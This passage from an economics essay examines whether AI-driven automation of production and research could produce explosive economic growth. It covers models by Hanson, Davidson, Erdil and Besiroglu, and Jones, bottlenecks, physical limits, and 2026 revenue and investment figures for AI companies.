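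If prices stopped falling, machine labour would raise growth by half instead of tenfold, partly because diminishing returns prevent the economy from growing quickly just by building more of everything. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, which has no such diminishing returns, growth can exceed 30% even if prices stay constant.

Human wages rise along with output per person as long as people do most of the jobs. After the switch to machine workers, people compete with them, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. The number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year. Hanson notes that people could still get richer quickly if they kept a constant fraction of all capital, since their income would then come from ownership. Wages could also keep rising if people especially valued being served by other humans. If that kept labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero,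 the economy would double every 27 months and human wages would grow with it.

In the model, the shift from human to machine work can be gradual. In a version with many kinds of jobs, computers first take those where people have the smallest advantage. In Hanson's example, jobs are ranked by human advantage, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in only four years.

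Hanson argued that such fast growth was plausible by citing his work on growth modes. The median forecast in that work was that the economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened. The missed date doesn't affect the reasoning about machine labour, but it weakens the historical support Hanson offered for it.

### When machines also do research

So far the machines have only produced goods, and growth has been fast but steady. If they also do research, they restart the feedback loop that broke down when people began to have smaller families. In the new loop, as Davidson describes it, more ideas lead to more output, which leads to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

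Whether the loop accelerates depends on two numbers. One is the returns to scale, d, on everything that output can buy. If doubling all those inputs doubles output at a given level of technology, d is 1. The other is β, from Jones's equation, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling research effort eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^(1/β). Growth accelerates if

d + 1/β > 1

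For example, suppose that d is 1 and β is 3. Doubling every input, including the machines that do research, doubles output directly and eventually improves technology by 26%. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold, so the next doubling comes sooner. If d were only 0.6, the same doubling of inputs would raise output only 1.9-fold, and growth would slow.

The table applies this condition to several ways of using machines, with β at 3 and capital's share at 0.3.

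| What machine labour does | d | 1/β | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production only | 1 | No feedback to research | Steady growth, fast if machines are cheap |
| Research only | 0.3 | 0.33 | Faster growth, but no acceleration |
| Production and research | 1 | 0.33 | Acceleration |
| Production and research, but a fifth of output depends on fixed inputs such as land | 0.8 | 0.33 | Acceleration |

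This fits the conclusion of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, revised in 2025. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in nearly every model they consider, but automating research alone might not. If people still have to make the goods, better ideas don't increase the number of workers who can use them.

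Acceleration can be slow, however. With d at 1 and β at 3, the scale exponent B is 1/(1 + β), or 0.25. An economy that started at 3% growth would then take about 120 years to reach 30%, and would be 10,000 times larger by then. Forecasts of explosive growth this century therefore depend not only on the feedback loop but also on either machines so cheap that growth is already high when the loop begins, or fields of research where ideas are much easier to find.

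### How likely Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu think it is

Davidson wrote his 2021 report to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She had estimated a chance of about 50% by 2050, and 80% by 2100, of AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons to think these probabilities were too high, and concluded that it didn't.

His first argument is that if the feedback between people and ideas explains why growth accelerated before 1880, a similar loop with AI systems in place of people should make it accelerate again. The second uses models that economists designed to explain the steady growth since 1900. These typically predict explosive growth too if they are changed so that capital can replace labour very effectively. The third applies even if one trusts none of these models. Growth has risen greatly over history, and 120 steady years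 aren't enough to rule out another rise.

The second argument is the most useful because it doesn't need ancient population figures. But it isn't independent of the first, since both rely on increasing returns to inputs that output can buy. The third is only a reason not to give explosive growth a probability near zero. Davidson also finds it highly plausible that growth will stagnate as the number of researchers grows more slowly. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gives explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

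Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%. They are more confident than comparing 50% with 30% suggests, because their estimate also allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the two mechanisms already described, cheap machine workers and the return of the ideas feedback loop, and add a third. Even if automation raises output only once, the rise could be large enough to produce explosive growth for a time. In their example, machines do nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, and all human workers move to the remaining tenth. Output rises a hundredfold if tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another. Output would grow 31% a year if this rise took 17 years, but less than 10% a year if it took 50. They consider this their weakest argument. If machines increased the effort going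 into each automated task only tenfold, for instance, output could rise at most tenfold.

They then go through nine objections. They think explosive growth is unlikely to be blocked by regulation, by shortages of inputs such as land and energy, by slow automation, by AI systems that don't reliably do what people want, or by faulty economic statistics. They think it very unlikely that research would turn out to be too hard.

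Even if each obstacle to explosive growth is unlikely to block it, the chance that at least one will can be much higher. With five independent obstacles that each had a 15% chance of blocking it, that chance would be 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against treating the obstacles as independent, because several depend on how badly a few unautomated tasks would limit everything else. This dependence makes the combined chance smaller than 56%, but it also means that one mistaken assumption could make several obstacles serious at once.

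### A network of research sectors

A single β for the whole economy hides large differences. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy but only 0.2 for computer chips. Better chips and software also increase the amount of research that AI systems can do in every other field.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections as a network of research sectors, in which progress in one can make research in the others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop, and an economic loop reinforces it because higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The same economists note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that leading AI companies have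 said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, so the question has practical importance.

A simplified version with two sectors, software and chips, shows how such a condition works. Suppose that the amount of research AI systems can do equals the quality of software times the quality of chips, and that machines do a fraction f of the research in each sector. If AI research capacity rises by 1%, research effort in a sector rises by f%, and its technology eventually improves by f/β%. Those improvements feed back into AI research capacity, so growth is explosive if

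f/β for software + f/β for chips > 1

Suppose β is 0.2 for chips, the figure from Bloom and colleagues, and 1.2 for software, a value chosen only for illustration. Fully automating software research then adds 1/1.2, or 0.83, to the total. This is less than 1, so improvements in software alone would eventually peter out. But automating just 5% of chip research adds 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, which brings the total to 1.08. A little automation in a field where progress is relatively easy can therefore make up for the weakness of the software loop. Higher output would also pay for more chips, which would raise the total further.

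In a simulation of the full model calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues similarly find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research produces a singularity within six years. They find that this holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Growth can't literally become infinite, but the result shows how little automation outside software the model needs to produce runaway growth.

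The next table shows what happens in the simplified version before that point, assuming machines do the same share of research in both sectors and people do the rest.

| Share of research that machines do | Long-run growth of technology, compared with no automation |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.3 times as fast |
| 9.4% | 2 times |
| 12% | 2.9 times |
| 15% | 6.8 times |
| 17% | About 100 times |
| Above 17.1% | Explosive |

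In this version, whenever an explosion is possible, doubling long-run growth takes more than half as much automation as an explosion does, whatever the values of β. If the explosion begins when machines do a share f* of research, growth has already doubled when their share reaches f* / (2 − f*), which is always more than half of f*. Someone who expects AI research to double long-run growth but considers an explosion absurd is therefore assuming that automation will stop within a fairly narrow range, here between 9.4% and 17.1% of research.

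The right values for software are hard to estimate. The usual method, described in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms improved faster, 1/β is above 1, and software research could explode by itself once AI systems did all of it. But that record comes from research teams that grew over many years. If many AI researchers were added suddenly, each might achieve much less, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI argues that such limits on parallel work could delay an explosion.

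Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by two of the network model's authors, estimates separately how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress on its own. It gives about 50% for software improvements, about 65% for better chip designs, and about 80% for producing more chips. The order makes sense, because building another factory, though the slowest of the three routes, is a more predictable way to get more computing power than finding another algorithm.

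### What the models prove and what they assume

In all these models, output grows much faster than it does now if machines can do all the work that people do, they cost little enough compared with what they earn, and people reinvest enough of the proceeds. If the machines also do research and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, growth accelerates. The mathematics is sound, and these results hold across models that differ in many other ways.

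The models can't show that the conditions will be met. Hanson assumes that a computer can take any job once it is cheap enough, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume that as much computation as a brain performs will be enough to do a person's work. The agreement among so many growth models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all start from the same assumption about what machines can do. Jones and Tonetti argue that if some necessary tasks still need people, those tasks can hold back total output even when machines do most of the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are using economic models far outside the range where anyone has tested them.

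### Do the results depend on exact numbers?

Critics of such models sometimes object that they work only if a parameter has exactly the right value. Roodman's point about steady growth applies when capital buys labour, because growth then stays constant only if d is exactly 1.

But explosive growth doesn't require the knife-edge condition that constant growth does. With the estimates of research difficulty that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the feedback loop accelerates for any d above 0.68. They think d is probably well above that for labour and capital, though other inputs could lower it.

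Even without research, slightly diminishing returns would take a long time to matter. If d is 0.95, the growth rate before depreciation halves only after the capital stock has grown about a millionfold, and if d is 0.9, after it has grown a thousandfold. The fast period ends early only if returns diminish much more strongly. If d is 0.7, growth halves by the time the stock is ten times larger.

Some versions are very sensitive to small changes, though. Hanson also tried a model where technology improves with production experience, and set the learning rates to reproduce today's growth. Moving 0.009 of human labour's exponent of 0.25 to computers cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 0.01 removes steady growth. The model is this sensitive because the learning rates that reproduce modern growth happen to place it very close to its threshold. Hanson left it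 out of the main estimates, and it would be rash to conclude from it that one more percentage point of automation would cause an explosion in growth.

Small changes in numbers that nobody knows well can also determine whether the network model's condition is met. In the two-sector example, raising software's β from 1.2 to 1.4 lowers the total from 1.08 to 0.96, and growth no longer explodes. But technology in the two sectors would still eventually grow more than 20 times as fast as without automation. An economy just below the threshold would look much like one just above it for a long time, so small errors in β matter less than whether machines can do the research at all.

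## What could hold a new force back

Most production needs several inputs at once, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce. A restaurant with a thousand robot cooks and one human waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can manage. If an input other than machines stays scarce, that bottleneck may hold growth down however fast the number of machines rises.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

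Suppose output depends equally on two inputs, x and y, with a substitution power of −1. The formula then becomes

output = 1 / (½ × 1/x + ½ × 1/y)

Both inputs start at 1, which makes output 1. The table shows what happens when x grows and y doesn't.

| Amount of x | Output |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

As x grows, 1/x shrinks towards zero and the bottom of the fraction approaches ½, so output can at most double, however large x becomes. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in x, and the next tenfold increase raises output by only 9%.

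The ceiling is higher if machines can do more than half of the work. In the next table, production consists of many equally important tasks, the substitution power is still −1, and machines can do some of the tasks in unlimited amounts. In the middle column, people stay in their old tasks. In the last column, people replaced by machines move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if people don't move | Output if people move |
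| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.02 times as high | 1.04 times as high |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Machines that do 2% of tasks perfectly make hardly any difference. Raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% matters far more than raising it from zero to 50%, because each of the last tasks holds back everything else.

### What is essential and hard to improve

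The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2018 paper. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critical essay from the American think tank FAI, quotes Charles Jones's summary that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what we are good at.

In their model, automation has two opposite effects on the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. Machines take over more tasks, which raises the share. But the products of those tasks become cheap, and people spend a smaller part of their income on them, which lowers it. The effects can cancel out, so that growth stays steady and the owners earn well under 100% of income even when machines do nearly every task. Economists call the underlying pattern Baumol's cost disease. For example, televisions have become cheap while child care has become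 expensive.

The same thing can happen in research, and it would weaken the feedback loop in which AI systems produce ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks weak links and thinks growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of them. Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

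Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much weak links have mattered so far. In the American industries they study, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gain from automating a task therefore builds slowly. With a gap of 3 points, a machine's productivity relative to a person's takes about 23 years to double. According to Markus' Academy's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for about half of past growth.

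Jones and Tonetti's projections, which they label preliminary, are modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their figures as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because machines will take over tasks sooner.

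Much of this disagreement is about the speed of automation, which matters a great deal in the simple model. Suppose that machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year and that people move to the remaining ones. Output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% a year after half a century. Growth doesn't pass 30% a year until year 93, when only 8% of the tasks are left. If machines take over 5% of today's tasks every year, growth passes 30% in year 13. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that automation at a constant pace produces slow growth for a long time and extremely fast growth at the end. Decades of modest growth would therefore be consistent with explosive growth later, but they wouldn't be evidence for it, since growth would look just as modest if automation were going to stop halfway.

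### Nordhaus's tests

If information technology were on its way to replacing the rest of the economy, national statistics should show signs of it before growth took off. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data. The results here come from a 2017 draft of his paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he published in 2021.

He first simulated a takeover. The number of workers is constant, computers and software improve by 10% a year, and the substitution power between them and workers is 0.2. Growth is unremarkable for decades but becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By then, capital earns nearly all income. Wage growth still accelerates, reaching 200% a year by year 80, because even a tiny share of such an enormous economy is large.

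He then compared the American economy with this pattern in six ways.

| Sign of an approaching takeover | What the American data showed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital replaces labour easily (substitution power above 0) | Close to 0, and the data can't settle the sign | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Fails |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passes |
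| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | It has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Fails |
| Information technology is a rising share of all capital | Rising overall, though the share of computers has recently fallen | Passes |
| Official figures are hiding fast growth, which would show up in industries that use the technology | No broad rise in those industries' productivity up to 2014 | Fails |

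Nordhaus concluded that a singularity is not near, and even the two signs that passed suggest a distant date. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital earns about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock.

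He also tested whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods getting cheaper fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012, these goods tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Communications and information products became cheaper and still gained share, but a statistical test on the six categories showed no consistent pattern.

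The tests are good evidence that computers were not already taking over the economy by about 2015. They are much weaker evidence about machine labour, because a machine that replaces an accountant may have a very different substitution power from a computer that helps one. The rise in capital's share is also hard to interpret. Some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement errors, so neither the rise nor its failure to be faster is strong evidence either way.

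### How a bottleneck can disappear

A bottleneck lasts only while machines can't do the scarce task. In Nordhaus's example, reducing the number of pilots on an aeroplane from two to one doubles the number of flights per pilot, but reducing it from one to none means that the supply of pilots no longer limits flights. Experience with the first change would not reveal the effect of the second.

People can also find ways to do without a task that machines can't perform. Electric street lamps made the lamplighter's round unnecessary, and washing machines clean clothes without scrubbing them on a board. If one service becomes much more expensive than a rough equivalent, customers can switch. These adjustments take time, so short-run data probably make replacement look harder than it is over several decades.

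FAI offers the counterexample of a pizzeria that reinvests its profits and keeps getting more efficient. The pizzeria will not grow forever, because people eventually tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and knowing how to make pizza is of limited use in making hamburgers. This is a good reason to doubt that any single product could take over an economy, but it applies less to machine labour, which could make both pizza and hamburgers.

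A stronger counterargument is that innovation creates new tasks. Nordhaus describes work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which machines take over old tasks while people move to new and more complex ones. By the time AI can do everything that people did in 2016, the tasks will have changed. Nordhaus thinks sufficiently intelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appear, since they would also do the automating, but he calls this highly speculative.

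How severe the remaining bottlenecks would be depends on the substitution power, and estimates vary. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study of the American economy that implies values between about −1.2 and −0.14 for capital and labour, and they think only a value below −2 would block very large gains. I find this less comforting than they do, because the study measures how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. The bottlenecks depend on how easily the things machines can make replace the things they can't, and nobody can measure that before knowing which tasks will be left.

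### Laws, factories and slow experiments

Governments could create bottlenecks deliberately. They could restrict the computation that developers use to train AI systems, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so that developers can't use most data. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be enormous and the cost of building a capable system would keep falling. They expect the rules to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

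Their main historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But England was trying to keep other countries from using a technology that it used eagerly itself, so the example provides little evidence about whether voters would accept machines in their own hospitals. A country could also fall behind for a long time before it changed its rules, and if the largest economies all had similar rules, none would fall behind the others.

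Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as a law. If people can't trust a system to work unsupervised, somebody has to check its work, and checking becomes the scarce task. Erdil and Besiroglu think unreliability could plausibly block explosive growth if people still had to do a quarter of tasks and the substitution power was about −2.

Factories and power stations also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. An AI program that could do any job would therefore have had too few chips at first to transform the world economy. However, China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require roughly twice the fastest pace on record, which doesn't seem impossible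 if machines do the construction. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years between investing and benefiting lower growth only slightly.

Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate how often unexpected bottlenecks appear. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since early farming, with one major bottleneck, slower population growth, in that time. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth rises a further tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower because the combined returns to labour and capital seem more than strong enough to accelerate growth. An estimate based on one past case can't be precise, but 40% seems a reasonable starting point for anyone who doubts the growth models.

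Some experiments can't be rushed. A trial of whether a drug prevents disease over ten years takes ten years, and tree breeders have to wait for their trees to grow. Trials also can't be run at the same time if each depends on the result of the one before. For an industry to grow by 30% a year from a sequence of two-year experiments, each experiment would have to raise output by 69%. With ten-year experiments, each would have to raise it nearly fourteenfold, which seems unachievable in most fields. But simulation could replace some experiments, and other industries could grow in the meantime by using existing knowledge more widely.

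### Work that people want other people to do

People may prefer a human even where a machine does the job better. Computers play better chess than any person, yet spectators still follow human tournaments. Some people may also prefer human therapists and teachers.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on human work for 5% to 10% of today's tasks, and they consider a substitution power of about −0.4 realistic. If workers moved into those tasks, output could still rise by a factor of one thousand to tens of thousands. Under much less favourable assumptions, with people insisting on human work for a quarter of tasks and a power of −2, output could rise eightfold, which would be enough for growth of 30% a year if it happened within eight years.

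So a taste for human work probably wouldn't prevent large growth, but it could keep machines from accounting for most activity. Suppose people keep a tenth of tasks and all move into them, while machines make a thousand times as much of everything else as before. With a substitution power of −1, output rises about 92-fold, but people earn 92% of all income because what machines make has become almost free.

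Baristas are a mild example of this. Coffee machines can already pour coffee, but according to FAI, the average barista in Washington, DC, earned $17.47 an hour in 2023, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. Customers in Washington are richer and can pay more for someone to serve them. The difference in wages has little to do with how well people in the two places make coffee.

Even with a small share of income, the machines would still matter. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively while consumers' tastes held down measured output. They also note that if AI systems could own property and spend money, prices would reflect those systems' preferences, and they might not value service by human waiters.

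### Energy and matter

Human energy use is about 1/9,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it grows in step with output, the time until it reaches that ceiling is

years = ln 9,000 / ln (1 + growth rate)

This gives about 35 years at 30% annual growth and about 310 years at 3%. The practical ceiling is lower because crops, forests and the weather depend on the same sunlight.

The physicist Tom Murphy has calculated how long growth could continue with more ambitious sources of energy. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) reports his results for energy use that rises 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, energy use would match the sun's entire output in 1,350 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined in 2,500. The next table gives the equivalent times for other growth rates.

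| Ceiling on energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 310 | 35 |
| The sun's entire output | 1,050 | 120 |
| The output of every star in the galaxy | 1,950 | 220 |

Nobody could reach the last ceiling in that time, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. After about 1,400 years of 2.3% annual growth in energy use, any power source on Earth would have to produce more power than the sun, so fusion wouldn't help much.

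These dates depend little on how much energy people use now. Erdil and Besiroglu put current use at 0.01% of the energy reaching Earth in one passage and at roughly 0.1% in another. That tenfold difference changes the date by only nine years at 30% growth, or 78 years at 3%. Land would run short sooner if the built-up area had to grow as fast as output. About 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which leaves room for about 16 years of 30% growth, although people can also build upwards.

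Output can grow faster than energy use, though. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. He argues that improvements like this could in theory keep up with growth in production and so offset physical limits.

But the faster output grows, the faster efficiency has to improve to make a difference. If output needs 2% less energy per unit each year, 3% growth reaches the ceiling in about 970 years instead of about 310, but 30% growth reaches it in 38 years instead of 35. Computing also has unusual room for efficiency gains, because we are not close to any minimum size for a bit, whereas heating a house or lifting a tonne of steel takes a certain amount of energy. By the bottleneck formula, output can grow without limit on a fixed supply of energy only if the substitution power between energy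 and everything else is zero or higher.

Even computing has limits. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that computers doubling in power every two years would reach the theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram machine within 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that no civilisation could keep up this pace for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light.

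Vinding quotes a similar argument from Hanson about matter. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If it kept doubling at that rate for 3,000 years, or 200 times, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as one person's consumption today. With a doubling time of 15 days, which is within the range Hanson predicts for the next growth mode, those 200 doublings would take just over eight years.

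Vinding concludes that growth must fall to nearly zero soon on a cosmic timescale, and that the present is therefore a very unusual period. The argument is convincing about how long growth can last, since any ceiling on size limits the number of doublings, and faster growth uses them up sooner. But it doesn't limit how fast growth can be in the meantime. Vinding also suggests that the growth rate may already have peaked, but this relies on the slowdown since the 1960s rather than on physics.

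### Roodman's collapse

Roodman objects that standard growth models treat production as if it left its inputs untouched. Real economies consume fuel and soil and release waste, and the flow of useful energy from the sun and the Earth's interior limits how much they can do.

To explore this, he changed a simulation in which technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources produce output. In the original version, natural resources stay constant and output explodes around 1800. In the new version, resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up in proportion to output. At first the economy is so small that resources increase, so the explosion comes about 1,000 years earlier. But as output takes off, resources plummet, and output soon falls to zero.

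The simulated economy's output collapses to zero because the economy keeps using resources at a rate that depends on output, however little is left. Losing 99% of its resources would reduce output by only 37% if everything else stayed the same. In reality, rising prices would encourage people to use less and look for replacements, at least for resources that someone owns. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly for this reason. The danger seems greater for things without a price, such as a stable climate.

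The simulation shows that the same feedback that produces an explosion can produce a collapse if growth destroys something it needs. Roodman therefore takes the infinities in simpler models as a possible sign that the human economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse.

### Which limits come in time to prevent a takeover

A new force can take over before a physical limit stops its growth. In the earlier example of a sector that starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every two years, the whole economy is less than four times its original size when the sector makes up half of it, and about 24 times when the sector makes up 90%. If energy use kept pace with output, it wouldn't reach the limit set by sunlight for another 17 years. By the time the sector had to stop growing, it would make up nearly all of the economy.

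A negative substitution power works differently, because it prevents the sector's share from rising in the first place. A machine that costs more than it earns has the same effect, as does a lasting ban in all the major economies. A preference for human work can keep machines' share of income low even while their physical output multiplies. The demand for human work in areas such as child care and the courts therefore matters more to whether machines could come to account for most activity than physical limits such as the number of atoms in the galaxy.

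Physical shortages could still matter early if the new sector needed the scarce resource far more than the rest of the economy did. A sector that earned 1% of the world's income but used a quarter of its electricity could double only twice before it needed all of that electricity. To keep growing, it would have to use electricity more efficiently or build power stations as fast as it built machines.

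## How fast AI is growing now and how large it is

A new growth mode would start as a tiny part of the world economy that grew far faster than the rest and produced much of what it needed to keep growing. AI in 2026 is certainly small and growing fast. It is harder to establish whether AI contributes enough to its own growth, but this matters more, because many sectors have been small and grown fast for a time.

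### Size and speed

The best revenue figures are for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a regulatory filing described in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and the $10 billion reported for its third quarter comes from one unnamed person. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), which gives that figure, also reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

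The table compares both quarterly figures, multiplied by four, with a world economy of about $120 trillion a year. The investment figure is a Financial Times total of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026, including some non-AI spending. The electricity figure is the International Energy Agency's estimate for all data centres in 2024, when most of them did work other than AI.

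| Measure | Amount | Share of world total | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revenue | $68 billion a year | 0.06% of output | 12-fold in a year |
| OpenAI's revenue (unnamed source) | $40 billion a year | 0.03% of output | Nearly 3-fold in a year |
| Investment by four large technology companies | $725 billion | 0.6% of output, or about 2.4% of all investment | 77% in a year |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | – | Unknown | 3.3-fold a year |
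| Electricity used by data centres | 415 TWh | 1.5% of electricity | About 12% a year |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Epoch AI implying that AI chip capacity doubles every seven months. Nobody has a good figure for AI's share of the world's computing, partly because AI chips and phone processors do such different work.

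Revenue growth has already slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Over a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by a little under five. OpenAI may have slowed more abruptly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report from December, cites unnamed people who put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The company's finance chief has said publicly that it ended September close to that level. The September figure is higher than the $40 billion in the table because it describes the end of the quarter, after most of the quarter's growth.

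Two flat months after a disappointing product launch don't establish a trend, but they do show that a single quarter's growth rate can't support strong conclusions.

### When would AI match the rest of the economy?

Revenue at AI companies has typically grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues cite. By the share law, what matters is the gap between that rate and the growth of everything else. If the two developers' combined revenue of $108 billion tripled every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, the two would be equal after

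years = ln(120,000 / 108) / (ln 3 − ln 1.03) ≈ 6.6

Earlier counts, which put OpenAI at about $70 billion, gave a starting point of about $135 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the OpenAI figure has been revised to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point, and using the higher starting point would bring it forward by less than three months.

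| Growth of AI revenue | Years until it equals the rest of the economy |
| --- | --- |
| 4.7-fold a year (Anthropic's pace in the third quarter) | 4.6 |
| Triples every year | 6.6 |
| Doubles every year | 10.6 |
| 50% a year | 19 |
| 20% a year | 46 |

This is an exercise, and none of its rows is a forecast. World output counts value added, which is what a company sells minus what it buys from other companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue. Chipmakers and cloud companies earned much of that money, so adding their sales to Anthropic's would count it twice.

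Spending on AI also replaces other spending. If a company stops paying contractors $1 million a year to write software and pays an AI developer $1 million instead, AI revenue rises, but world output increases only if the contractors find other useful work or the company gets more software for its money.

Prices are also falling. Anthropic's filing says that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Higher usage more than made up for this, and revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. AI therefore isn't yet behaving like artificial light, which became so cheap that its share of spending hardly changed, though three quarters of a year is a short record to judge by.

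### Growth paid for by other people

A sector that draws its inputs from the rest of the economy has to slow down once it becomes large, and AI still relies heavily on outside money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million, and would have made a profit without stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations.

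The companies' spending commitments are far larger than their losses. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) gives $447.5 billion as the amount due before the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. That is one and a half times the company's current annualised revenue. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. If it spreads the payments evenly over four years, it will pay nearly four times its annualised revenue each year.

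Investment in AI shows how much people expect it to earn, and that investment would look the same if they were wrong. The large cloud companies paid for the first phase of building from their own cash but have lately turned to borrowing and selling shares. Investors can stop supplying money long before the world runs out of chips or electricity.

British railways are a useful comparison because they also grew quickly on investors' expectations. Economic historians put the network at about 1,500 miles in 1840, 6,000 in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860. It grew by about 15% a year in the 1840s, 4% in the 1850s and under 2% for the rest of the century. Investment peaked at nearly 7% of national income in 1847 and fell to around 2% by the early 1850s. Railway receipts kept growing for decades but were still only about a twentieth of national income in 1900.

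By that standard the AI boom is not yet exceptionally large. Even if the four technology companies spent all their $725 billion in the United States, that would be a little over 2% of American output. The railways eventually carried far more people and goods than anything before them, but they ran out of places where another line was worth building, and railways could not help find new ones. AI could avoid that limit if it helped to make better AI.

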